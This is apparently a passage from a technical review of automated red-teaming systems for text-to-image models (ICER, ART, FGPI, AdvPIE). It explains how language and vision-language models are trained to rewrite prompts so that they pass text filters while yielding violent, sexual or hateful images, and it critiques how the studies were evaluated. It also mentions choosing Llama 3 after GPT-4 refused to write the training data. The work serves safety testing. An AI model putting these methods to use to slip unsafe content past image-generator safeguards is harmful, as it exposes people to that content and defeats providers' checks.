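A rewriting system can succeed while ignoring the seed. If the store contains a prompt that reliably produces an unsafe picture, the writer could return something close to it for every request and succeed each time. The results would then show that one prompt works but provide no information about the other seeds.

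ICER guards against this with an image-similarity check, using a threshold of 0.7. Comparing images makes sense because a rewrite is supposed to change the words. A text comparison would wrongly reject a rewrite that shares almost no vocabulary with the original prompt but leads to the same scene. The check can still fail, because two images can be alike in composition and style but differ in the detail that makes one of them harmful.

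### Separating replay from the instructions

ICER's LLM also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, with every request. A capable model with good instructions may rewrite prompts successfully without any examples, so ICER's overall success rate can't show whether the stored experience helps.

*In-Context Experience Replay Facilitates Safety Red-Teaming of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares a single pass using fixed examples with full-length runs using replay. The longer runs include more attempts, so they could succeed more often even if replay didn't help.

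The paper therefore also compares results with and without replay under otherwise comparable conditions. It separates the effect of the system prompt from that of replay with an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a system to measure what each contributes. These two tests are better evidence than the full-length runs for the title's claim that replay makes red-teaming easier.

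## ART: a writer and an image reader trained to work together

ART (Automatic Red-Teaming) pairs a model that writes prompts with a second model that looks at each picture and writes advice on how to change the prompt. FLIRT's writer, by contrast, receives examples of prompts that worked but no description of the pictures. Guanlin Li, Kangjie Chen and colleagues, who presented *ART* at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024, were looking for safe prompts that give ordinary users unsafe pictures. Their test therefore counts a prompt that openly asks for gore as a failure, even if the picture is gory.

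Volunteers had already written prompts of this kind for Adversarial Nibbler, a Google project. Li and colleagues objected that such work is expensive, that an open project can't easily protect its volunteers' welfare, and that people from different cultures disagree about what is harmful. They wanted a system that could find such prompts automatically.

### Why ART splits the task

ART uses one model to read the image and another to write the next prompt. A single VLM could in principle do both, but it would have to recognize seven kinds of harm, know how a harmless sentence can lead to each of them, and write prompts the way people do. Li and colleagues divided the work because they expected a single model to require better training data and a larger size.

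| Role | Model | What it receives | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image reader ("Guide Model") | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, an open VLM | The latest prompt, its picture, a category of harm and that category's keywords | Written advice on changing the prompt |
| Writer ("Writer Model") | Llama-2-7B, an open LLM from Meta | The latest prompt, the advice, the category and its keywords | The next prompt |
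| Judges ("Judge Models") | Four text classifiers and six image classifiers | Every prompt after the run, and new pictures from the safe ones | A label, safe or unsafe |

The argument for splitting the task is plausible, but Li and colleagues do not test it in *ART*. They call a lone VLM's performance "suboptimal" without giving figures. A year later, *Automated Red Teaming for Text-to-Image Models through Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used one VLM for the whole task, the same LLaVA model that ART uses only to read images.

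### Three datasets from one gallery

Neither model could do its task as downloaded, so Li and colleagues fine-tuned both. Their data came from Lexica, the gallery used to build the I2P test set. They used ChatGPT to generate topics related to each of the seven I2P categories and settled on 81 keywords, about three times as many as Schramowski and colleagues had used. Some of the additions stretch the idea of harm, such as natural disasters and extreme poverty in the shocking category, and addiction and trauma in the self-harm category.

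For each keyword, they collected 1,000 prompts with their pictures. They removed every prompt flagged by any of three text classifiers, then kept only the pictures that at least one of three image classifiers flagged as unsafe. This left 8,183 different prompts with at least one picture each, about a tenth of the 81,000 search results. The average prompt is 25 words long and belongs to 1.9 categories. The sexual category has the most keywords (19) but the fewest prompts (1,075), presumably because more of its prompts are explicit and fail the text check.

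One flag out of three is enough for inclusion, so the collection also includes classifier errors. In *ART*'s sample entry, no classifier scores any of the three pictures above 0.38, yet the same prompt appears later as an example answer in the writer's training data.

Real people typed these prompts, so ART is closer to ordinary use than a system that rewrites harmful requests. But the prompts were selected using keywords because their pictures were harmful, and some of the people who typed them may have wanted those pictures. Li and colleagues note that five of the training prompts use the same innocent-looking substitute for a gory detail, which seems deliberate.

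Li and colleagues next trained the image reader to give advice. No examples of such advice existed, so they generated them from pairs of prompts. Suppose the forbidden categories are hats and umbrellas. The program picks a prompt from each, say a day at the races, whose picture is full of hats, and a rainy morning commute, whose picture is full of umbrellas. Llama 3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, receives both prompts and writes general instructions for turning the first into the second, such as adding wet weather and replacing the racegoers with commuters. The image reader then trains on the race picture, the race prompt and the word "umbrellas", with Llama 3's instructions as the correct answer. Li and colleagues made 29,745 of these training items. They chose Llama 3 after testing several models because most of the others, including GPT-4, refused to write the instructions.

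Once trained, the image reader gives its own advice on the race picture, and the writer learns to produce the rainy-morning prompt from the race prompt, that advice and the word "umbrellas". Li and colleagues trained the writer on 31,086 such examples and kept another 1,646 for testing.

They fine-tuned both models with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves a model's original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of weights *W*, the corrected grid is

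*W* + (*α* / *r*) *B* *A*

where *α* is a fixed scaling factor and *r*, the rank, sets the size of the correction. A grid with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds 16.8 million numbers. At rank 8, the setting for the writer, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096, so training has to find only 65,536 numbers. The account glli has posted the writer's correction on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *ART_WriterModel*, an 80-megabyte file. Training took 14.6 hours for the image reader and 7.4 hours for the writer on four graphics cards.

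### What the models could learn from this data

Llama 3 wrote its instructions from the two prompts, without the pictures. The image reader could therefore learn to reproduce them from the prompt and the category, without using the picture. The three conversations printed in *ART* don't settle whether it did. In one, the advice mentions nothing specific to the picture and recommends changing things like the setting, lighting and camera angle. In the other two, the advice mentions particular objects, but the image reader could have taken them from the prompt.

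The writer's data has a similar gap, because the image reader gives its advice without access to the prompt the writer must produce. The advice and the correct answer can therefore have little in common. In the printed item, the advice is about a soldier in a war landscape, while the answer describes a comic-book character. Items like this teach the writer what sort of prompt belongs to each category, but do little to teach it to follow the advice closely.

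Li and colleagues acknowledge that the datasets contain mismatches, because models generated them and no person checked them. Small faults passed from one model to the next. For example, Llama 3's printed instructions begin with a fragment of a word, and so does the image reader's advice in all three printed conversations.

The writer may also repeat prompts from its training data. *ART* illustrates the violence category with a prompt from its writer that Xu and colleagues also print, with different punctuation, as one they collected from Lexica. Unless Xu and colleagues mislabeled it, the writer reproduced somebody's prompt instead of composing a new one. Li and colleagues don't report how often this happened. The writer didn't copy every prompt, because another of their examples combines two celebrities who never appear in the same training prompt.

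### One run

Every run starts with the prompt "a pic of a cat", a category of harm and all the category's keywords. The writer first turns the prompt into one for that category, without advice from the image reader. The run then continues for 50 rounds of about 20 seconds each. In each round, the target model generates a picture from the latest prompt, the image reader writes a few hundred words of advice, and the writer produces the next prompt.

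For a category *c*, let *x*ₜ be the prompt in round *t*, *i*ₜ its picture and *s*ₜ the advice. With *T* for the target model, *G* for the image reader and *W* now for the writer, a round is

*i*ₜ = *T*(*x*ₜ)

*s*ₜ = *G*(*x*ₜ, *i*ₜ, *c*)

*x*ₜ₊₁ = *W*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ, *c*)

To save memory, Li and colleagues gave the two models only the latest prompt, so these formulas leave out earlier rounds and neither model has a record of previous attempts.

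The judges play no part in the rounds either and run only after all of them are over. The released code for *ART* has separate scripts for running the conversation, generating the pictures for scoring and applying the judges. In the umbrella example, a prompt that produced three umbrellas would lead to new advice and a new prompt, just as one that produced none would. If a prompt mentioned umbrellas openly, the writer would still build on it in the next round. Xu and colleagues consider the missing feedback a main weakness of ART and blame it for low efficiency.

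Keeping the judges out prevents the writer from adapting its prompts to their mistakes during a run. This protection is only partial, because six of the ten judges had already been used to select the training data. Li and colleagues added the other four to reduce this problem.

Unlike FLIRT, which builds up a list of prompts that worked, ART keeps no record of its successes, so its fiftieth prompt may be no better than its fifth. Li and colleagues report totals for whole runs rather than results by round, so their results don't show whether the prompts improve as the conversation goes on. ART may work more as a steady source of varied prompts about a chosen kind of harm than as a search that gets better at finding a weakness.

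Much of the variety comes from randomness. Li and colleagues set the writer's temperature to 3.5. At that setting, a word that would be 100 times as likely as another at temperature 1 is only about 3.7 times as likely to be chosen, before other settings take effect. They found that high temperatures made the prompts more varied. By their measures, ART's prompts were more diverse than those of a curiosity-driven writer in every category.

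### How the test worked

Li and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and XL. They ran ART five times for each category, with different random seeds. Each run produced 51 prompts, including the one from before the first round, so there were 255 prompts per category and 1,785 per target model.

Four text judges first checked each prompt: the three text classifiers from the data collection and Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta. A flag from any of them excluded the prompt. For each remaining prompt, the target model generated five new pictures with different seeds, and six image judges checked them. These were the three image classifiers from the data collection, a fine-tuned version of Q16, a classifier called the multi-head detector, and Stable Diffusion's own checker. The prompt counted as a success if any judge flagged any picture, so each prompt had 30 chances to succeed.

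Li and colleagues ran the generators without safeguards to measure the models themselves. They added a negative prompt, a list of things to keep out of the picture, as many users do to improve quality. The negative prompt replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so the picture moves away from the listed items. Most of the list concerns blur and bad anatomy, but it also contains "horror" and "disgusting", which may have prevented some unsafe pictures.

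### Results against other methods

On Stable Diffusion 1.5, Li and colleagues compared ART with three other sources of prompts: ordinary photo captions from the standard image collection MSCOCO, a curiosity-driven writer they trained with Hong and colleagues' code, and prompts printed in the Groot paper.

| Source of prompts | Prompts | Passed the text judges | Successes among safe prompts | Successes among all prompts |
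|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions | 255 | 97.3% | 6.5% | 6.27% |
| Curiosity-driven writer | 255 | 90.6% | 48.9% | 44.31% |
| Groot | 231 | 43.7% | 69.3% | 30.30% |
| ART | 1,785 | 87.6% | 64.2% | 56.25% |

The captions show how much the judges flag when nobody is looking for harm. Li and colleagues attribute most of that 6% to sensitive classifiers. The 6% is also more relevant than ART's 56% to the risk ordinary users face, because ART asks its image reader in every round how to bring the picture closer to a harmful category.

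Among prompts that passed the text judges, Groot's succeeded more often than ART's. Groot falls behind overall because more than half of its prompts failed that check. Its developers had also written the prompts for DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, and Li and colleagues reused them without running Groot against Stable Diffusion. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how well Groot would do if it could adapt to that model.

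ART's lead over the curiosity-driven writer also depends on the mix of categories. That writer was trained with a single detector of not-safe-for-work pictures, the same kind of reward Hong and colleagues used when testing their method on Stable Diffusion 2.1. ART's 56.25% is an average over seven categories, five of which are well outside such a detector's scope: hate, harassment, self-harm, shocking subjects and illegal activity. In the sexual category, which best matches the detector, ART succeeded with 124 of 255 prompts and the curiosity-driven writer with 113. If all the prompts were independent, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. ART's clearer advantage is that it lets a tester choose the category.

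Li and colleagues left FLIRT out of their comparison because every prompt they generated with it was openly harmful. A version of FLIRT with the low-toxicity term in its scoring rule would have been a fairer baseline.

The evaluation also lacks the most informative comparison, which would feed the target model the Lexica prompts that ART learned from, unchanged. Those prompts had already led to flagged pictures. Xu and colleagues, whose team includes two of ART's authors, later ran this test with 560 of them on Stable Diffusion 2.1. Of the unchanged prompts, 28.04% passed the text judges and produced an unsafe picture. When ART used the same prompts as seeds, the figure was 50.89%. ART therefore improves considerably on the prompts it learned from, and the 50.89% is not far below the 57.87% that Li and colleagues report for the same model with a slightly different set of judges.

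### Differences between models and harms

The next table gives ART's successes as a share of all its prompts.

| Category | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 53% | 57% | 64% |
| Harassment | 53% | 54% | 69% |
| Violence | 73% | 63% | 67% |
| Self-harm | 54% | 60% | 62% |
| Sexual | 49% | 49% | 53% |
| Shocking | 59% | 62% | 65% |
| Illegal activity | 54% | 61% | 62% |
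| Overall | 56.25% | 57.87% | 63.31% |

Li and colleagues give no error bars and state that they don't consider statistical significance crucial to their experiments. Chance could easily explain the difference between versions 1.5 and 2.1 in this table. XL's seven-point lead over version 1.5 would be about four standard errors if every prompt were independent, but each prompt in a run builds on the previous one, so the real uncertainty is larger.

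The ART paper attributes XL's higher rate to its size, arguing that a larger network is more creative and therefore riskier. The experiment can't isolate the effect of size, because XL differs from the older versions in other ways too. ART also wrote a new set of prompts for each model, so the prompts may account for part of the difference. Running one fixed set through all three models would have removed that doubt.

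The ranking of categories varies between model versions. Li and colleagues describe harassment as too abstract to succeed often, and among safe prompts it had the lowest success rate on versions 1.5 and 2.1, but it had the highest on XL.

Stability AI had filtered sexual pictures out of the training data for version 2.1, but ART had 124 successes in the sexual category on both 1.5 and 2.1. Li and colleagues conclude that the filtering did not achieve its aim. Among the individual judges, however, Stable Diffusion's own checker, which looks for sexual content, flagged 78 pictures from version 1.5 and only 46 from version 2.1. The fine-tuned Q16, which covers a wider range of harms, flagged 118 from version 1.5 and 165 from version 2.1. The filtering may therefore have reduced nudity, while an increase in other flagged content kept the number of successes the same.

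The judges also disagreed on a larger scale. Of the 7,815 pictures that version 1.5 generated from safe prompts, Stable Diffusion's checker flagged 189 and Q16 flagged 1,616. Either the checker missed most of the unsafe pictures or Q16 flagged many acceptable ones, and probably both. No person labeled the pictures, so the study can't show how much each error contributes to the gap.

Li and colleagues also varied the guidance scale from 2.5 to 12.5 and tried six image sizes on version 1.5. The share of safe prompts hardly changed. The success rate varied without a clear pattern, which they guess reflects the model's training data. They ran each setting only once, with 51 prompts per category. A sample that small has a standard error of about seven percentage points, so the test could have detected only large effects.

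All three models belong to the family that generated Lexica's pictures, so ART's writer was trained on prompts already known to produce unsafe images in models closely related to its targets, though Li and colleagues also report high success rates on FLUX.

### DALL·E 3 and Midjourney

Li and colleagues also tried several of ART's safe prompts on two commercial services, DALL·E 3 and Midjourney, as available in 2024. DALL·E 3 returned some pictures with nudity, blood, violence or illegal activity, although they were milder than Stable Diffusion's. Midjourney was stricter about sexual content but still generated scenes of violence and illegal activity.

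These case studies don't include success rates, the number of prompts the researchers tried, or the number the services refused. They show only that such failures occurred. This supports the researchers' modest claim that the services' checks on prompts and pictures were "not entirely effective", but it isn't enough to compare the two services with each other or with Stable Diffusion.

### Limits and missing tests

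The image reader can look at only one picture at a time, so its advice depends on the seed. If one picture in five from a prompt contains an umbrella, the image reader sees no umbrella 80% of the time and gives advice as though the prompt had failed. The five extra pictures at the end correct the score for that prompt, but they come too late to affect the conversation.

Li and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their judges. Most of the people who labeled Q16's training data were from North America, and three researchers from Asia labeled the data for the multi-head detector and the fine-tuned Q16. Using several classifiers makes it less likely that a harmful picture escapes all of them, but their false alarms also add up. The writer also learned biases from the gallery, including a tendency to associate hate with particular countries and religions.

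The largest gap is that Li and colleagues never ran the loop without the image reader, or with the picture withheld from it, so their results don't show that looking at the pictures helps. The writer might do as well with the category and keywords alone, or with the same general advice every time. One test would be to give the image reader a picture from a different prompt and leave everything else unchanged. If the success rate stayed the same, the picture would be contributing nothing. The pictures may not help because Llama 3 never saw them when it wrote the advice that the image reader learned to imitate.

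Ma and colleagues ran a related test on their own system, which also shows each picture to the model that writes the prompts. When they removed the labels, scores and written reasons that accompany the picture, the success rate for sexual content on a safety-trained version of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fell from 37.67% to 27.33% under one judge. The test did not include the reverse case, removing the picture but keeping the written advice.

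## FGPI: one vision-language model that gives feedback, plans and rewrites

Feedback-Guided Prompt Iteration (FGPI), which Xu and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, uses a single model for both of ART's jobs. They fine-tuned the VLM that ART uses to read images so that it also writes the next prompt. They also added the judges' verdicts on the latest prompt and picture to the model's input in every round.

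### One round

In each round, the VLM receives the latest prompt and its picture, the judges' labels for both, the category of harm, and some keywords. In the feedback stage, it describes how well the picture fits the category and whether the prompt passed. In the guide stage, it writes instructions for changing the prompt and explains them. In the rewrite stage, it writes the new prompt, which goes to the target model and then to the judges. The run stops once a safe prompt produces an unsafe picture.

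Suppose again that umbrellas are forbidden. The prompt asks for a sunny street, and the text and image labels are both "safe", so the VLM suggests rain. If the next prompt mentions umbrellas openly, the picture is full of them, but the text label is "unsafe". The search would seem to have succeeded from the picture alone, but because of the text label, the VLM has to make the prompt more innocent while keeping the rain.

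ART's vision-language model comments on every image, but its loop does not use the judges' verdicts. Xu and colleagues write that ART lacks a feedback mechanism, which is true of the verdicts but not of the comments.

FGPI uses the same judges to steer the search and to score it, so if a judge flags a picture by mistake, the run ends and counts as a success. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that their judges check whether a picture is harmful, but not whether the harm belongs to the category under test. A run testing for hate can therefore end with a picture of an injury.

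### The training conversations

The VLM learned this routine from more than 6,000 conversations. Their starting material came from ART's collection of Lexica prompts, Adversarial Nibbler and a research dataset called Unsafe Diffusion. A VLM described each picture, and Llama 3.3, a language model with 70 billion parameters, then used the description to write the feedback, the instructions and the new prompt. The advice in ART's training data was not based on descriptions of the pictures.

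Some of the collected prompts had failed, either because the text judges flagged them or because the images they produced were harmless. Llama 3.3 started from each failed prompt and tried to write a better one.

Other prompts had already succeeded and left nothing to improve, so Xu and colleagues worked backwards from them. Llama 3.3 identified the strategy behind each successful prompt and rewrote the prompt to remove it. An image generator then produced an image from the harmless version, and the detectors checked it. The pair could then serve as a training example, with the harmless version as the starting point and the original prompt as the correct answer. In the umbrella example, Llama 3.3 would make the rainy street dry, and the VLM would learn to add the rain back.

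The answer in a reversed pair is known to work. The two prompts also describe nearly the same scene, so the instructions fit the change better than in ART's randomly matched pairs. But every harmless version made this way is one edit away from a success, while a prompt that fails in a real run may not be fixable with a single edit.

In 5,671 of the conversations, the starting prompt and its picture were both safe, and in 727 both were unsafe. The VLM was therefore trained on about eight times as many examples of making a safe prompt more harmful as of making an openly harmful prompt look innocent. Fine-tuning took about three hours on two graphics cards, far less than for ART.

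### The test with 560 seeds

For the main comparison, Xu and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 without safeguards, using 80 Lexica prompts for each of the seven I2P categories as seeds. The model generated five images per prompt. Three text detectors checked the prompts and five image detectors checked the images. A prompt or image counted as unsafe if any one detector flagged it.

| Method | Prompts that passed the text judges | Unsafe picture, any prompt | Unsafe picture from a safe prompt |
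|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched seeds | 94.6% | 30.4% | 28.0% |
| FLIRT | 54.6% | 70.0% | 31.8% |
| ART | 92.7% | 56.4% | 50.9% |
| FGPI, single-turn | 97.0% | 77.9% | 76.6% |

FLIRT often produced unsafe pictures, but nearly half of its prompts failed the text check. In single-turn FGPI, the VLM completes all three stages in one reply. A multi-turn version spreads them over three replies and did about equally well, at 75.7% after correcting two table entries that appear to be swapped. On a separate set of 231 openly harmful seeds, single-turn FGPI reached 71.0%, compared with 37.2% for SneakyPrompt and 52.4% for a rerun of Groot.

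The methods had different numbers of tries. FGPI could rewrite each seed up to three times and needed only one success. FLIRT's 560 prompts each counted once, and ART appears to have rewritten each seed once, since its total was also 560. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), which examines how researchers use attack success rates, points out that repeated attempts raise the rate of any attack when one success is enough. After its first rewrite, FGPI had succeeded on 47.1% of the seeds, slightly fewer than ART's 50.9%, so its lead in the table may come from the extra rounds.

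FGPI's successes also appear to include seeds that needed no rewriting, since the run stops at the first success. If so, 157 of its 429 successes were seeds that worked unchanged, and three rounds produced successes from about two-thirds of the remaining 403 seeds. The seeds came from the same ART dataset that supplied some of the training conversations, and Xu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the two sets apart.

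On five open models (three versions of Stable Diffusion, FLUX.1-dev and DeepFloyd IF), FGPI succeeded on 89% to 96% of the seeds within five rounds and on more than 98% within ten. But because one flag is enough for a seed to count as a success, the success rate will approach 100% with more rounds whenever each round has some chance of a flag, even a false one. In ART's test, a similar panel of judges flagged pictures from 6.5% of ordinary captions that had passed the text check. At that rate, ten harmless prompts would have about a 49% chance of producing at least one flagged picture.

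Image size also affected the results. In smaller tests on Stable Diffusion 2.1 without seeds, the average success rate rose from 76% at 256 × 256 pixels to 87% at 1,024 × 1,024. Xu and colleagues suggest that larger images show the contents of a prompt more accurately. The guidance scale made little difference.

### Transfer between models

Xu and colleagues then took the prompts that had succeeded on one model within three rounds and tested them on the other models, again with five pictures each. In this table, the rows show the model on which FGPI found the prompts, and the columns show the model on which they were then tested.

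| Found on | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion XL | FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 72.8% | 78.1% | 87.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 81.9% | 100% | 81.4% | 86.8% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 80.3% | 71.3% | 100% | 88.5% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 81.4% | 70.3% | 78.4% | 100% |

The 100% entries result from how Xu and colleagues chose the prompts. Rerunning the prompts on the same model with new random seeds would probably give lower scores, which would be a better baseline for the other figures.

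Leaving those entries aside, the numbers within each column differ by at most about three points, so it hardly matters which model FGPI used to find a prompt. The target model matters more, with Stable Diffusion 2.1 the most resistant and FLUX.1-dev the least. The small differences within columns suggest that the prompts describe scenes any of these models will generate, rather than exploiting a weakness of one model. They could also mean that the judges flag certain scenes whichever model generates them, because the same panel scored every test.

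### Which strategies the model named

The VLM writes down its reasons before each rewrite, and Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to sort the reasons behind 500 successful prompts. The stated reasons included "visual similarity" for 59.6% of the prompts, "unsafe combination" for 40.2%, "word play" for 31.4%, "cultural references" for 12.6%, "cultural deficits" for 2.6% and other strategies for 2.4%. The percentages add up to more than 100 because four in ten successful prompts involved more than one strategy.

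The tally counts the strategies the VLM planned, which may not be what made the picture unsafe. The VLM's training conversations included these named strategies, so their frequency may reflect the training data more than the target model's weaknesses. There is also no matching tally for failed prompts. If the VLM named visual similarity in 60% of its failures too, the strategy would be common but not especially effective. To decide what to repair first, a developer would need each strategy's success rate.

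### DALL·E 3 and the reliability of the judges

The closed service in the study was DALL·E 3, which has its own safeguards. Xu and colleagues ran 140 trials, 20 per category, without seeds and with at most three rounds of rewriting. DALL·E 3 refused 12.1% of requests at the start and 6.4% after three rounds. Safe prompts led to a flagged picture in 73 trials (52.1%) at the start and 118 (84.3%) by the end.

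If any prompt that led to a flagged picture counts as a success, FGPI succeeded in 18 to 20 of the 20 trials in each of six categories, but in only 6 of the 20 trials for sexual content. Three rounds added only one success in that category. Xu and colleagues think OpenAI gives sexual content priority in its safety system.

The starting rate of 52.1% is well above the 33.9% that FGPI achieved on unprotected Stable Diffusion 2.1 in the same kind of test. This may be because DALL·E 3 followed the prompts more closely, but the judges may also have flagged more of its harmless pictures.

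Later work gives reason to doubt FGPI's set of detectors. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026) collected human labels for 433 DALL·E 3 pictures related to hate, self-injury, suicide and graphic violence. Annotators considered 20% of all the pictures explicit violations, compared with 24% of those the detectors flagged, so a flag provided little information. However, borderline pictures counted as acceptable, and the annotators often disagreed.

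Kharlapenko and colleagues also tried to reproduce FGPI's results. They found no usable code or training data, so they rebuilt the method from its description and tested it for nudity on a newer open model, FLUX.2-klein, behind a lenient filter. Of 75 prompts, 55 succeeded according to the judge that guided the search, but only 5 did according to a judge they had calibrated against human labels. Fine-tuning raised the share of pictures that the calibrated judge classified as violations only from 2.5% to 2.9%. Using the calibrated judge during training raised the share to 8.3%, but it was zero behind a strict filter.

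They were comparing FGPI with their own method and describe their version of FGPI as a best effort, so its low score can't be attributed to the original system. But a faulty reconstruction doesn't explain the difference between 55 and 5, because both figures come from the same prompts, scored by two different judges.

### Does the iteration help?

FGPI's central claim is that the VLM improves a prompt by studying why the last one failed. The best data for testing this come from 560 runs on Stable Diffusion 2.1 without seeds, 80 per category. The VLM wrote its first prompt from a category and some randomly chosen keywords, and revised it only if it failed. Safe prompts had succeeded in 33.9% of runs at round 0, 51.1% after round 1, 78.2% after round 3 and 87.7% after round 5.

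More tries raise the success rate even if the VLM learns nothing from its failures. If every fresh prompt has a chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *n* prompts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.339, the chance that at least one independent prompt succeeds is about 56% for two prompts, 81% for four and 92% for six. These correspond to rounds 1, 3 and 5, because round 0 also uses a prompt. FGPI did worse at all three, which would suggest that the VLM should throw away each failed prompt and start again.

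That conclusion is premature because the formula assumes that all runs are equally difficult. Each run keeps the same category and keywords throughout, and some runs are much harder than others. Easy runs tend to succeed on the first prompt, so later prompts go mostly to the hard ones, where the chance of success is below 33.9%. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a theoretical paper on repeated attempts, proves that unequal difficulty always lowers the success rate below what the formula predicts, and that a wider spread of difficulty lowers it further.

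The next table shows how much this could matter. The column on unequal categories uses the spread in success rates among the unmodified Lexica seeds, from 19% for harassment to 43% for violence, scaled to the same average. The last column assumes that half the runs have a 50% chance of success with each prompt and the other half have an 18% chance.

| After round | Prompts per run, at most | FGPI | Fresh prompts, equal difficulty | Fresh prompts, unequal categories | Fresh prompts, half easy and half hard |
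|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 33.9% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| 1 | 2 | 51.1% | 56% | 56% | 54% |
| 3 | 4 | 78.2% | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| 5 | 6 | 87.7% | 92% | 90% | 84% |

Differences between categories explain only part of redrawing's apparent advantage. Keywords within a category also differ in difficulty, and if they vary moderately, as the last column assumes, FGPI would be ahead from round 3 onward. The published totals aren't enough to tell which case is closer to the truth.

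The success rate among unfinished runs was 26% in round 1, then averaged about 33% per round in rounds 2 and 3 and 25% in rounds 4 and 5. If the VLM were only drawing fresh prompts, this rate should not rise except by chance, because the remaining runs get harder. The higher average in rounds 2 and 3 is therefore a modest sign that revision helps. But the first revision did worse than the first prompt, and the rate did not improve steadily after that.

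On DALL·E 3, four fresh prompts per trial at each category's starting success rate would give about 115 successes in 120 trials across the six categories other than sexual content, and FGPI had 114. For sexual content, fresh prompts would give about 14 successes in 20 trials, and FGPI had 6. The starting rates are rough because there were so few trials, but the six easier categories provide no evidence that revising a prompt works better than drawing a new one.

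A control run would settle this by having the same VLM write a fresh prompt after each failure, using the same category and keywords but without seeing the old prompt, picture or verdict. The run would match FGPI in its number of prompts and pictures, its judges and its stopping rule. A second control would show the VLM its old prompt and tell it only that the prompt had failed. Comparing this second control with full FGPI would isolate the value of the picture and the verdicts.

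Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran this kind of experiment on programming tasks, with up to eight retries. A model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 74.9% of the tasks when it retried from scratch and 68.8% when it saw its failed program, whether or not it also received the test results. A model with 7 billion parameters, about the size of FGPI's, did equally well either way, within the margin of error. Verma attributes the smaller model's lower score to anchoring, meaning that models that saw their failed program often returned almost the same one. FGPI's VLM might do better, because Xu and colleagues trained it specifically to revise, and a failed image prompt may be a more useful starting point than a broken program.

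The control should also account for the text that the model writes. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares self-correction methods for language models at equal compute, because an answer followed by three rounds of criticism and rewriting takes seven model calls instead of one. Multi-turn FGPI needs three replies for every new prompt, so a control with the same compute could try more fresh prompts, as long as the comparison also counts the compute used to generate and judge their images.

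For image generators, the closest existing control is Ma and colleagues' test without written feedback, but the model writing the prompts still saw the images, so it was not starting afresh.

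## AdvPIE: using accumulated feedback without training the agents

That test was part of a study of AdvPIE (Adversarial Probing for Implicit Vulnerabilities), a system that Ma and colleagues built without training any model. The writer is an unmodified LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B, the VLM that the developers of ART and FGPI both fine-tuned. Google's Gemma 3, a VLM with 4 billion parameters, is both the image reader and the judge. Because neither model's weights change, prompts can improve during a run only through the history of earlier prompts, pictures and verdicts. The program shows part of this history to the writer and also uses it to make some words more likely and others less likely.

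AdvPIE combines a record of past successes, like FLIRT's, with comments on the picture, like those in ART and FGPI.

### What the judge returns

In each round, the target model generates three pictures from the prompt, and the writer sees the one that Gemma scores as most harmful. This reduces the problem ART has from judging a prompt by a single picture. If a prompt produces an umbrella in one picture out of five, a set of three pictures will include an umbrella 49% of the time.

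Gemma assesses the prompt and the picture separately. Each assessment consists of a label, a harm score from −1 (harmless) to 1 (harmful), a category of harm and a written reason. In the umbrella example, an assessment might look like this:

| | Prompt: people walking to work on a rainy morning | Its picture |
|---|---|---|
| Label | safe | unsafe |
| Score | −0.9 | 0.8 |
| Category | none | umbrellas |
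| Reason | It mentions only rain and commuters. | Three people are carrying umbrellas. |

The writer's input includes an assessment and a detailed description of the picture. The template that Ma and colleagues print does not include the assessment of the prompt, which affects the search through the combined score described below.

### The memory and the comparison

The program also keeps a list of past prompts whose pictures Gemma labeled unsafe, ranked by the picture's harm score. It shows the top few to the writer as examples, so that good ideas aren't lost after several bad rounds. It also compares the scores of the last two pictures and tells the writer whether the latest change helped.

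An earlier experiment on text suggests that a scored history should help. In *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (2023), a language model without further training wrote instructions to help another model solve school mathematics problems. When it wrote 50 instructions in a single step, none did better than the starting instruction, which reached 64.4% accuracy on the training questions. When it wrote eight at a time and saw its earlier instructions with their accuracies, it found one that reached 78.2% by the fifth step, after about 40 instructions. Showing the accuracies also worked better than listing the instructions in order without them. The experiment is close to the control missing from the FGPI study, but mathematics questions have correct answers, so they give a much cleaner signal than an image judge.

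AdvPIE retains what it learns only while the program supplies the history, so a new run without the old history starts from the beginning. *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (2026) makes this point about agents with fixed weights in general, which may improve a great deal with their notes but are no more competent without them.

### The combined score

A harmful picture is only half of what AdvPIE looks for, because the prompt must also appear safe. The program therefore combines the two harm scores:

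combined score = 0.8 × picture's harm score − 0.2 × prompt's harm score

Suppose one prompt describes the rainy commute and another openly asks for a crowd under umbrellas. The second produces a picture with more umbrellas, so its picture scores 0.9 instead of 0.8, but the prompt also scores 0.9 for harm. The results are:

rainy commute: 0.8 × 0.8 − 0.2 × (−0.9) = 0.64 + 0.18 = 0.82

crowd under umbrellas: 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.72 − 0.18 = 0.54

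The rainy commute ranks first although its picture is slightly less harmful, because subtracting a negative number rewards its harmless wording.

The penalty for openly harmful prompts is mild. A prompt with the maximum harm score of 1 still gets a positive combined score if its picture scores above 0.25, and it ranks above a completely harmless prompt if its picture scores more than 0.5 higher. Ma and colleagues chose these weights to keep the search from becoming too cautious. In their tests on open models, a separate text filter removes openly harmful prompts in every round, which limits the effect of the weak penalty.

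The ranking that decides which prompts enter the list of examples uses only the picture's score, not the combined score, so the crowd under umbrellas would come first if it passed the filter.

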